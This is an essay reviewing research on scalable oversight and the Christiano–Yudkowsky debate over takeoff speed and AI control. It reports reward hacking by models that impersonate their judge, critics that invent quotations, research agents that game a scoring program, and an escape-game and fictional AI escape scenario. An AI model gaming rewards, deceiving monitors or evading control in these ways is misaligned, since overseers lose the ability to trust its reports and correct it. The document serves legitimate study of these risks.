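Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, probably because a large model has already learned much of what it needs from its general training, and the weak labels only have to draw it out. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25 percent, but it rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where those answers conflicted with the labels.

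Chess puzzles were harder. Students could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. With any given supervisor, larger students recovered less. Results were worst in reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of a chatbot's answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap, and hardly ever more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was fairly close in size. Intermediate models had helped with chess, but they helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

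No single capability gap between overseer and system was therefore safe across all tasks. A wide gap did much less harm on language tasks than in chess. Keeping the gap narrow gave little protection in reward modelling, the closest of these tasks to real oversight.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) later found the same pattern as in chess when an old image-recognition network supervised a stronger one. The share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on how well the stronger model can do. These limits depend largely on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The paper also warns against training the stronger model for too long.

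Burns and colleagues had run into that last problem. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with the correct answers, would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks.

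### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. They call the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to get past it the Houdini. If their ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

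1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent of the time.

These ratings apply to one game at a time. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The researchers then had models play four games that imitate parts of oversight.

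| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the attacker much more than the reviewer | 10.0% |
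| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the monitor but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

These estimates are low even though they assume the best number of intermediate stages of oversight for each game. The estimate for Debate is higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four estimates are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the general ratings of the models in the study ranged only from 1103 to 1377.

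The effect of greater ability in each game may be more informative than the success rates. Backdoor Code is worrying because attackers gain so much from greater ability. But stronger models only wrote working backdoors more often, and those backdoors were no harder to detect. In Wargames, greater ability helps only the monitor, but the estimated success rate is the lowest of the four games, presumably because the monitor starts so far behind.

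### How large a step should be

Engels and colleagues also modelled oversight in stages, where each model that a Guard has successfully overseen becomes the Guard for a stronger one. This is close to Christiano's induction with numbers attached. Every stage has to succeed. In the simplest version, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, and the chance of getting through all the stages is

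[1 / (1 + 10^((s − a)/400))]^(D/s).

Here D is the total rise in general ability, s is the rise at each stage, and a is the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. The table applies this formula to a rise of 1,200 points.

| Overseer's lead at equal ability | One step of 1,200 | Steps of 400 | Steps of 200 | Steps of 100 | Steps of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 9% | 75% | 83% | 81% | 51% |
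| 400 points | 1% | 13% | 19% | 14% | 0.2% |
| None | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the overseer has no lead, extra stages only add chances to fail, so a single step is the least bad choice. If its lead is very large, the best step size is about 174 points.

The reason is the same as in the toy model of step size, where smaller steps helped only if halving them cut the risk per step by more than half. With a lead of 800 points, the risk of failure is 9.1 percent for a step of 400 points, 3.1 percent for 200 and 1.7 percent for 100. Going from 400 to 200 cuts the risk per step by about two thirds, which more than makes up for the extra steps, but going from 200 to 100 cuts it by less than half, which isn't enough.

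On this model, failure becomes gradually more likely as steps get larger. With the same 800-point lead, the risk is 24 percent for a 600-point step and 50 percent for an 800-point step. But the risk never falls below about 1 percent, however small the step, and it accumulates over a plan with hundreds of stages. Christiano wanted overseers to search for failures repeatedly, which would lower this minimum if the searches failed independently.

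The smoothness comes partly from the method, though. The Elo formula is itself a smooth curve, and the researchers fitted simple lines to results from a narrow range of models. They also told the Houdini to attack in every game, so the games could not reveal the sudden failure of oversight that would come from the AI Yudkowsky feared, one that behaves well until it is confident it can hide everything. Winning a game also shows only that the overseer stopped one attempt, whereas the induction requires the loser to be a trustworthy overseer for the next stage.

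### Help from debaters and critics

One way to help a weaker overseer is debate, which Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue against each other, and the overseer judges which is right. If it is easier to expose a false argument than to defend one, the overseer may be able to supervise models much more capable than itself.

It matters a great deal whether the judge also hears from an opponent arguing the other side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Stronger advisers persuaded AI judges more often, and the judges became less accurate, so oversight got worse as the gap in ability between adviser and judge widened.

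Adding a critic can reverse this, but not reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weak models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it also heard from a critic than when it heard only from the model that gave the answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

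The judge did not need to be close to the debaters in ability. In one successful pairing, the debater could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5 percent. In a pairing that failed, the debater could solve 68 percent of the programming problems and the judge 59 percent. Success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

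Unlike those judges, the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) was used to train a model. It was a smaller Gemini model with no access to the answers, and it provided the rewards for training another Gemini model on competition mathematics. Without a critic, the model in training soon learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90 percent of its answers included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, its verdicts became less reliable, and the share of correct answers fell.

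The researchers then trained the same network to act as a critic as well. The judge's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of a 4.7-point gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which is the more useful result because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

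A weaker judge failed faster, and letting the model rebut the criticism partly made up for this. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that such training produces a critic that fools the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

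People may be better judges than weak models, and Christiano ultimately wanted people to be able to rely on the answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Arguments from a single adviser did not help. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

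Those gains are real, but random guessing would score 50 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Critics can also be weaker than the model they criticize. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had weak models suggest how stronger ones should revise their answers, then trained the stronger models on the best suggestions. A weak critic only has to suggest a useful direction for the revision, which is easier than solving the problem or judging the final answer. The suggestions improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, but the improvement depended heavily on the quality of the suggestions.

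In recursive critique, each critic has its own critic, which makes its work easier to check. Rounds of rebuttal are a small version of this, and the evidence that they help is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate, while Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped only when the judge was weak.

### AI systems that do the research

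AI can also work on finding better ways to supervise strong models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. In their setup, a small Qwen model supervised one with about eight times as many parameters. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and had recovered 23 percent of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

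The methods did not always work in new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some picked the questions they were least sure of, tried both possible answers and kept whichever raised the score. On the programming task, they ignored the weak supervisor and ran the code to find out whether it worked. Anyone who relies on such agents to improve oversight therefore needs a way to oversee them.

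Anthropic later ran an experiment that looks more like a step in Christiano's induction. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's safety scores and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent of that gap.

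A weaker model did nearly as well as the company's usual process, which is encouraging. But the scores came from benchmarks that cover a narrow range of known failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning. In the wider study, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because the model still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

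### Whether a supervisor can fall behind suddenly

In all these experiments, researchers choose the size of the gap between overseer and model. In December 2022 Christiano argued with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, about whether a small gap could suddenly become a large one by itself.

They discussed a simple arrangement with two AIs. A planner proposes actions, and a supervisor answers people's questions about what those actions would do. In Christiano's version, the two are parts of the same network and learn from the same experience, so if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor sees the result too. People use the supervisor's answers to decide how much to reward the planner, and they reward the supervisor for answers that seem accurate on close examination.

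Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge a plan's consequences only one day ahead. The planner learns not to propose plans that go wrong within a day. Once it can plan years ahead, it proposes a plan that will go wrong much later, and the supervisor approves it.

Christiano thought the story left out the important part, which is how the planner gained its new ability. The planner has never carried out a plan lasting years, so it can't have learned the ability from doing so. It may have learned to reason from general principles, or to repeat a short planning procedure many more times. Whatever the mechanism, he would argue that the supervisor could also use it to work out where the plan leads.

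Alfour suggested that a planner trained on harder and harder real tasks would eventually learn to discover new methods for itself. For instance, it might look up teaching techniques on the internet and try nine that fail before finding one that works. Christiano replied that Alfour had not explained why such discoveries would help the planner disempower people without also helping the supervisor recognize a plan to do so.

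Christiano did worry about a subtler gap, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The planner might use something the network knows about a plan that the supervisor's answers leave out. Training could teach the supervisor to report what the network believes, because this is one way to give good answers. But if people rate another kind of answer more highly, training will favour that instead.

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic shared a network with the model it criticized. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it on correct verdicts, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the truth. Sharing a network gave the critic the necessary knowledge, as Christiano expected, but conveying that knowledge to the overseer was harder.

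The planner may also get better feedback than the supervisor. If developers reward plans for their results, the planner can learn tricks that work for reasons nobody understands, while the supervisor learns only what people can confirm. Christiano usually imagined that people would reward a plan before seeing its results, which would remove much of this advantage.

Alfour, however, worried mainly about a good deal of the thinking moving outside the network, into notes, tools and other AI systems, which he expected to happen. He compared this to the way writing, states and markets changed what human societies pursue. A supervisor might then report everything the network believes and still miss a plan that exists only in the larger system. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle, even for a network with only pencil and paper.

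He did not think it showed that the original problem was hard. An AI that builds or joins a larger system has to keep that system aligned, just as people have to align the AI, but it will be able to work on the problem much faster than people can. Alfour would have to show why the danger would grow faster than the AI's ability to deal with it. They agreed that this was probably their main disagreement, but they ran out of time.

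Christiano was right to ask for a mechanism, because a sudden gap between two parts of one network must come from some difference between them. Alfour's larger system provides such a difference, and it is less hypothetical now that agents routinely keep notes and use tools. The studies in which teams of agents behaved worse than their individual members give Alfour's worry some support, though those teams mostly failed through carelessness and did not carry out a hidden plan.

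### Beyond human level

Calculating the performance gap recovered requires the correct answers, which people will not have for many of the tasks on which they most need help. The experiments may also make weak supervision look easier than it will be. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to repeat human mistakes. The large models in the study had no comparable practice at imitating the small ones.

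Those models had also been trained on many human-level answers before weak supervision began. No comparable supply of superhuman answers exists. Burns and colleagues partly tested whether this earlier exposure mattered by using an image model pretrained without labels, and it still did much better than its weak supervisor.

Christiano described a related problem to Alfour. A method that relies on human judges might work until models surpass those judges and then fail. Experiments with artificially weak overseers might not reveal this, because a language model has absorbed so much human judgement from its training text that it may behave well up to the human level anyway. He wanted experiments in which a model behaves well until it can incapacitate a weak overseer, and then does so with no earlier failed attempts. He thought such a result would persuade the leading AI companies to take the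 danger seriously.

Games have their own limits. In Wargames, another AI judged whether the escape had succeeded, and a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. In 12 percent of the stories, the AI was trying to manipulate the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma. The backdoors in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production.

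Mathematics may allow a better test, because AI has already proved theorems that people had failed to prove. Researchers could ask human judges to decide between two AIs that disagree about a proof, then use a proof checker to find out which AI was right. This would test oversight of a system that really is more capable than its judges, although no equivalent of a proof checker exists for a plan to train the next model.

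## Which objections would stand if progress were smooth

If each new model were only a little more capable than its overseers, and AI changed the economy gradually, some of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 would lose its force. How much depends on what he and Christiano disagreed about, and their own statements support different answers.

### A dispute about the size of the gap

In 2017 Christiano called the small gap between the smartest aligned system and the one being trained "a central feature of the problem", and said Yudkowsky's pessimism did not properly account for it.

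Yudkowsky's critique the following year gives this complaint a good deal of support, because many of the disasters in it involve a huge gap in intelligence. In one, a superintelligence learns to copy people, and ordinary people have to keep it honest. In another, a group searches for whatever will win its members' approval, becomes far cleverer than they are and tricks them. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". But these situations should not arise if the strongest untrusted system is never much cleverer than the strongest trusted one.

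Christiano later compared training to animal breeding, which he thought a better analogy than natural selection. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would keep those traits up to about the present level of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thought it might keep working far beyond that level. The breeders would improve along with the people they were breeding, so they would never have to judge anyone much cleverer than themselves.

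On this reading, Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he expects overseers to face a mind far more intelligent than their own, and people who don't expect that can dismiss most of his critique. Christiano did not go that far, and in the same 2017 exchange he worried about hidden optimizers and about groups that fail to stay aligned. He also expected even the careful breeding programme to break down eventually.

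He also meant a gap between a model and its overseer, while much of the 2021 argument was about economic growth. If the critique does depend only on continuity, it depends on whether training is continuous, and the two men spent most of their time trying to bet on other questions.

Amplification also creates its own gap, because it is meant to make a group more capable than its members. Developers can keep this gap small by using small groups or easy questions, but amplification would achieve nothing if they closed it completely.

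### Two separate disputes

In July 2018 Christiano guessed that half of the disagreement was about amplification and half was about whether anything like gradient descent could provide a worst-case guarantee. He did not mention the speed of progress in describing either half.

Yudkowsky gave a different list that month, with two main points. The first was that training by gradient descent would involve a long period of "Project Chaos and Software Despair" before it reliably produced the intended behaviour. The second was that developers would not find a simple form of deference that holds at every level of intelligence. A less central question for him was whether people can judge a chain of thought by inspecting one step at a time. Of these three points, only the first concerns time.

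Christiano had given another explanation in his replies to the original critique. He accepted that Yudkowsky had described real difficulties, but thought they probably disagreed partly about the alternatives to amplification. MIRI was then working on the theory of ideal reasoners, including how an agent could trust a successor it had designed. Christiano thought this would help only a little, and called it "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He would turn to it only if he became pessimistic enough to give up on large-scale machine learning. They could disagree about this at any speed of progress, but smooth progress favours Christiano's side, because it makes experiments on today's models more likely to apply to later ones.

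Yudkowsky also listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification:

- Developers can build AI able to copy people, and groups of such copies, before some other AI ends the world.
- The copies keep the goodness of the originals even though they are imperfect.
- A group of copies is powerful enough for one decisive act that protects the world, and its members' good intentions govern what the group does.
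- Developers can get faithful copies from learners they do not trust, at a tolerable cost in people and computing power.

Of the four conditions, the first is a deadline, the last is a budget, and the middle two don't involve time. Yudkowsky worried that arguing about the budget would create "the illusion of a political disagreement", and he asked to discuss the technical points first. Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical.

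Yudkowsky's remarks on takeoff support this reading less directly. In the September conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicted a jump, with economic growth staying at about 5 percent a year until everybody fell dead within seconds. But he also imagined a case in which a warning doesn't save the operators. They catch an early AI hiding things from them, get scared and stop to align it. He wrote that "they will not be able to align it", and that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead.

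He also complained that whenever he described a concrete scenario, people took it for "the lynchpin" of his worldview and thought any small change to it refuted him. He was defending his view of takeoff here, but the complaint applies equally to anyone who thinks his pessimism depends on one particular kind of intelligence explosion.

In another chat that September, published in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous questioner asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook was due mainly to technical or social problems. He answered that it was technical problems. Even if the social situation were much better, he thought everybody would still die, because a few cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building the AI "3 months or 2 years later". He was making a claim about rivals and did not address what would happen if progress were smooth. He addressed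 this more directly in 2025, when he told a reviewer that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

The two disputes are still not fully independent, because Christiano's answers rely on small steps. Informed oversight and the search for bad inputs both require an overseer that is smarter than the model being trained. Yudkowsky can make most of his objections without predicting a jump, but Christiano's answers to them assume that no large jump occurs in training.

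### One belief behind both disputes

Both disputes might also come from Yudkowsky's belief in a core of generality, a compact mechanism that makes a mind capable in many fields. This is an interpretation, and neither man puts it this way.

If there is such a mechanism, a sudden takeoff becomes much more likely, and most of the 2018 objections follow fairly naturally. Workers who lack the mechanism cannot add up to a mind that has it unless they are unknowingly running such a mind, as Yudkowsky suspected of the bureaucracy of one-day workers. A learner that can copy a person must already have the mechanism, so it becomes dangerous before it produces the first safe copy. Deference breaks down because the same mechanism makes a mind better at pursuing its own aims. Small steps also help little if one discovery separates ordinary AI from dangerous AI.

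One can attribute to Christiano the matching belief that intelligence consists of many ordinary skills which people can improve and combine piece by piece. If that is true, work would be easier to divide, progress would be more gradual, and there would be less reason to expect good behaviour to collapse at some threshold.

A commenter, apparently Christiano, came closest to saying this in early 2022, in the discussion that closed the series of conversations MIRI published. He guessed that on both takeoff and alignment, Yudkowsky believes in "strong regularities" that should hold in every plausible future. On this guess, when somebody describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky thinks it violates one of these regularities, while the other person thinks it is unlikely only in the way that any detailed story is. The guess concerns how Yudkowsky argues more than what he believes about minds.

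The interpretation makes sense of Yudkowsky's views as a whole, but it does not make them depend on one another. A Rubik's Cube program can hide a transmitter even if it has no core of generality. Shen and colleagues found that organizations of AI agents behaved less ethically than single models, though no new discovery separated the two. A core could also become more powerful gradually as developers add computing power, in which case takeoff might be smooth and the objections would remain.

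If one belief supported both positions, evidence against it should weaken both. This is hard to check in Yudkowsky's case. In a conversation with Ngo, he said he did not remember Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before takeoff changing his mind at all, although events such as AlphaZero had changed it a lot.

### Where time matters in the 2018 objections

In 2018, Yudkowsky made several assumptions about time. Most of them require a race, meaning that other developers are building dangerous AI and will not wait. A race can occur without a sudden jump in capability, and vice versa. Two companies can compete for decades while their products improve steadily, and a developer with no competitors could still make a sudden discovery.

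| Assumption | Does it need rivals? | Does it need a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is possible before AI that can copy people well enough | Yes | No |
| Careful developers lose time because they do not let their AI improve itself without restraint | Yes | Yes, rivals must be able to gain a lot from such an explosion |
| The scheme can be about 20 times slower than its rivals, but not a million times | Yes | No |
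| Safety problems add about two years of work | Yes | No |
| The recursion has to work on nearly the first try, within about six months | Yes, close behind | Not strictly, but a jump would make the deadline more plausible |

Yudkowsky thought no project could be a million times ahead of the rest of the world unless exceptionally competent and trustworthy governments kept the whole world under surveillance, and he didn't expect governments like that. A few months later he wanted a slowdown of no more than ten times. Christiano thought even ten times was almost hopeless, so on this point he was at least as worried about rivals as Yudkowsky.

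Even if progress is steady, with no jumps, a slower scheme lags behind its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of running a given AI halves every six months. A scheme that is 10 times slower than its rivals would then need about 20 months to match their present performance at the same cost. One that is 20 times slower would need a little over two years, and one that is a million times slower would need ten years.

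Falling behind matters less if progress is smooth. If AI becomes twice as useful every year, a team that is six months behind has a product 71 percent as useful as the leader's. A team that is two years behind because of extra safety work has one 25 percent as useful. That would be bad for business, but customers might still accept the weaker product if it were much safer, and a government could require them to. If the leader makes a sudden discovery, even a one-month delay could matter more than either of these delays would under smooth progress. The premise that teams are racing is therefore separate from the premise of a sudden jump, but a jump would make losing the race much worse.

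Yudkowsky illustrated the six-month deadline with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, such as pictures of faces, and another tries to detect them. These networks had been notoriously unstable. He wrote that in a world where Christiano's recursion worked quickly, they would have worked the first time and become stable within six months. Christiano replied that they pretty much had worked the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, thought of the idea over drinks and had a version running the same night. Christiano added that it would be fine if alignment went that well.

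He didn't mind a great deal of tinkering, provided that developers could do it while AI was still improving and that the work did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI. He hoped the result would be like a cryptography library, which needs only larger security settings once it works. But this reply depends on generalization being continuous, so that what worked on small models still works on large ones. AI developers lack the kind of mathematical reasons for expecting this that cryptographers have for expecting a longer key to be safer.

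Christiano did not think his whole strategy depended on alignment not needing constant new work. He wrote that even if Yudkowsky fully convinced him that it would, he would still be far from agreeing with MIRI's public position. He already gave that pessimistic possibility substantial weight, and was interested in institutions that could keep doing the work for as long as necessary.

### The objections in a smooth world

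The table takes each of Yudkowsky's main objections and asks what would remain if both training and economic impact were smooth.

| Objection | Kind of continuity it denies | What remains if training and impact are smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: aligned parts may not make an aligned whole | None | Nearly all of it |
| Imitation: a good enough copy requires a dangerous learner, and a rougher one may be unsafe | Training, in the claim about the learner | Rare errors and hidden aims |
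| Deference: willingness to accept correction does not survive growing intelligence | Generalization | Most of it, though developers get more chances to notice |
| Recursion: a chain of small steps cannot supply missing knowledge | Training, in the claim that even the first step needs a very smart AI | The general point, which Christiano largely accepted |
| Delay: safe methods arrive too late or run too slowly | None | The race, with a smaller penalty for second place |

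The composition objection is about a group at a single moment, so it applies no matter how quickly the next group arrives. Progress in many small rounds would change its form, however, because the successors of Yudkowsky's algebra students might know calculus that an earlier group had learned and passed on. What the group does would then be only slightly beyond its members' understanding. That should make harmful plans easier to notice, but a plan can still do harm through a single step that the members don't understand.

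Smooth progress weakens the imitation objection most. Yudkowsky thought that only a superintelligent learner could produce the first useful copy of a person, which would mean a huge gap at the start. But language models could imitate people usefully while far less capable than that. Gradual training does not remove his worry that training for one aim produces another, as the growth of reward-seeking in o3 suggests.

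In his claim about deference, Yudkowsky denies that generalization is continuous, so smoothness of the other two kinds cannot refute it. A slow rise in ability gives developers more time to test for bad behaviour and retrain the model. The extra time helps if deference weakens visibly, but much less if a model hides the change until it is confident that nobody can stop it.

Part of the recursion objection is that even the first step needs an AI smart enough to be dangerous. If training is smooth, there should be a period when AI can help somewhat without being dangerous. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests such a period exists, although Anthropic measured only known kinds of failure. The general argument about aeroplanes and birds does not depend on how fast AI progresses.

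### What a jump would do by itself

Suppose now that every other objection fails, and AI still makes a sudden leap. Whether this ruins amplification depends on where the leap occurs.

If the discontinuity occurs only in AI's effect on the economy, as when a company releases only the last of a hundred carefully checked models, capability amplification could still work. The induction from each model to the next would still hold, although the public and the government would have had no time to prepare.

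A leap in training is more dangerous because, in the model of Engels and colleagues, even an overseer with a big advantage usually fails when a single step is very large. But this matters only if the new system needs close supervision. If deference lasts by itself as intelligence grows, the system would still accept correction. Christiano did not want to rely on that, and a large leap would remove the continued oversight he was counting on.

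Developers might be able to divide the leap into smaller steps. If they discovered a much better way to train AI, they could first use it on a tiny model, have their existing systems check the result, and then gradually scale up. This would take time, and they could do it only if they recognized the discovery before training a full-sized model with it. A rival might also make the discovery and skip the intermediate steps. Christiano's system could then remain perfectly aligned but fail to meet his goal of competing with unaligned AI.

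Most of Yudkowsky's objections don't depend on a jump in capability, but a large enough jump during training could defeat the amplification scheme even if those objections were wrong.

### The 2025 argument about the book

The question came up again when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on fast takeoff but gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction. The book argues that humanity will have one chance to align a superintelligence, and Collier replied that people will have more than one if progress is continuous. She also pointed out that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once expected it to spend almost none there.

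In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he didn't believe his arguments depended on fast takeoff. Collier was not persuaded, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe that disaster is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025) defends the book. Harms, the MIRI researcher who proposed training AI to have deference as its only goal, thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but not essential to the argument. He thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book's fictional takeover so that the AI cannot improve itself much until after it has taken control, because they wanted to show that their argument does not require an intelligence explosion.

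Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that people detect too late to have more than one chance of deflecting it. Their existing spacecraft and earlier work help, but if they miss, everybody dies. Similarly, people can learn from weak AIs that misbehave, but they cannot practise on one that could take over the world. He expects Yudkowsky would call present alignment work relevant but insufficient. He also thinks an AI may not bother to scheme while it has no chance of success, so the first truly dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously.

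Harms is right that an irreversible failure allows only one try, however gradual the progress before it. But that doesn't show how likely the try is to fail. Student pilots also get only one first solo landing, and most survive it because it is similar to the landings they made with an instructor. So it is still crucial how similar superintelligence is to earlier AI, even if "fast takeoff" is the wrong name for that issue.

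In the comments, Collier agreed that her language had been too extreme. She had written several drafts trying to distinguish an intelligence explosion from other kinds of discontinuity. She still thought the book needed a fairly radical difference between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. In its story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to change itself and escape. A reader replied that Sable had the same general abilities as before and differed mainly in degree.

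Collier answered that the book is inconsistent, because if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, people's experience with those models should help them contain it. A second reader objected to her account of the story, saying that earlier versions of Sable had already had similar thoughts but had not been clever enough to act on them, and that the technical advances behind Sable were no greater than those between recent generations of real models. Collier's point about experience is still strong, but smaller changes can also defeat a safeguard. Another reader imagined an overseer with no sense of humour watching a model that gradually learns sarcasm. The model's words stay in plain English and its abilities barely change, but the overseer no longer understands what it means.

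One commenter rejected the idea of a single decisive system. He argued that if people gradually became smarter through genetic engineering, nobody would build "the superhuman" on a particular day. Engineered people would take over more jobs and gain more wealth and power over many years, and society could correct mistakes along the way. He expected AI to gain control just as gradually. Another reader answered that there is only one chance at the first irreversible failure. Anyone who rejects that argument has to claim that people will be able to contain every failure, including those of very powerful AI. A third thought that the point of no return might pass unnoticed, long before any AI openly took control.

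Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), described the missing step most clearly. He was sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with present techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. Concluding that any superintelligence will do so requires also assuming either that weaker AI will hardly change the world before superintelligence arrives, or that the changes it makes won't affect the outcome.

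The first assumption requires something like a jump, or superintelligence very soon. When Shlegeris worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought this was their argument, and he made it himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He now thinks they rely on the second assumption, which is compatible with smooth progress. He rejects it because he expects developers to have much more experience with misbehaving AI by then and many opportunities to reduce the risk. He also doubts that the company in Sable's story would suddenly run the AI on a vastly larger scale, as it does in the book, because he thinks engineers would probably increase the scale in stages for practical reasons. But he admits that a careless company would probably do badly even then.

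The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book overstated its case, even though he expects AI to accelerate its own development enormously and considers this the main challenge. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will take one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger explosion. He puts the risk of AI taking over at 1 to 10 percent. Someone can therefore expect rapid acceleration without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

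Rob Bensinger of MIRI told MacAskill, as Harms had told Collier, that present work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, when AIs of roughly human ability might help with the research and developers might gain time by keeping untrustworthy AIs under control. A reader of Shlegeris's review compared a similar hope to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but after some thought considered it "only moderately crazy".
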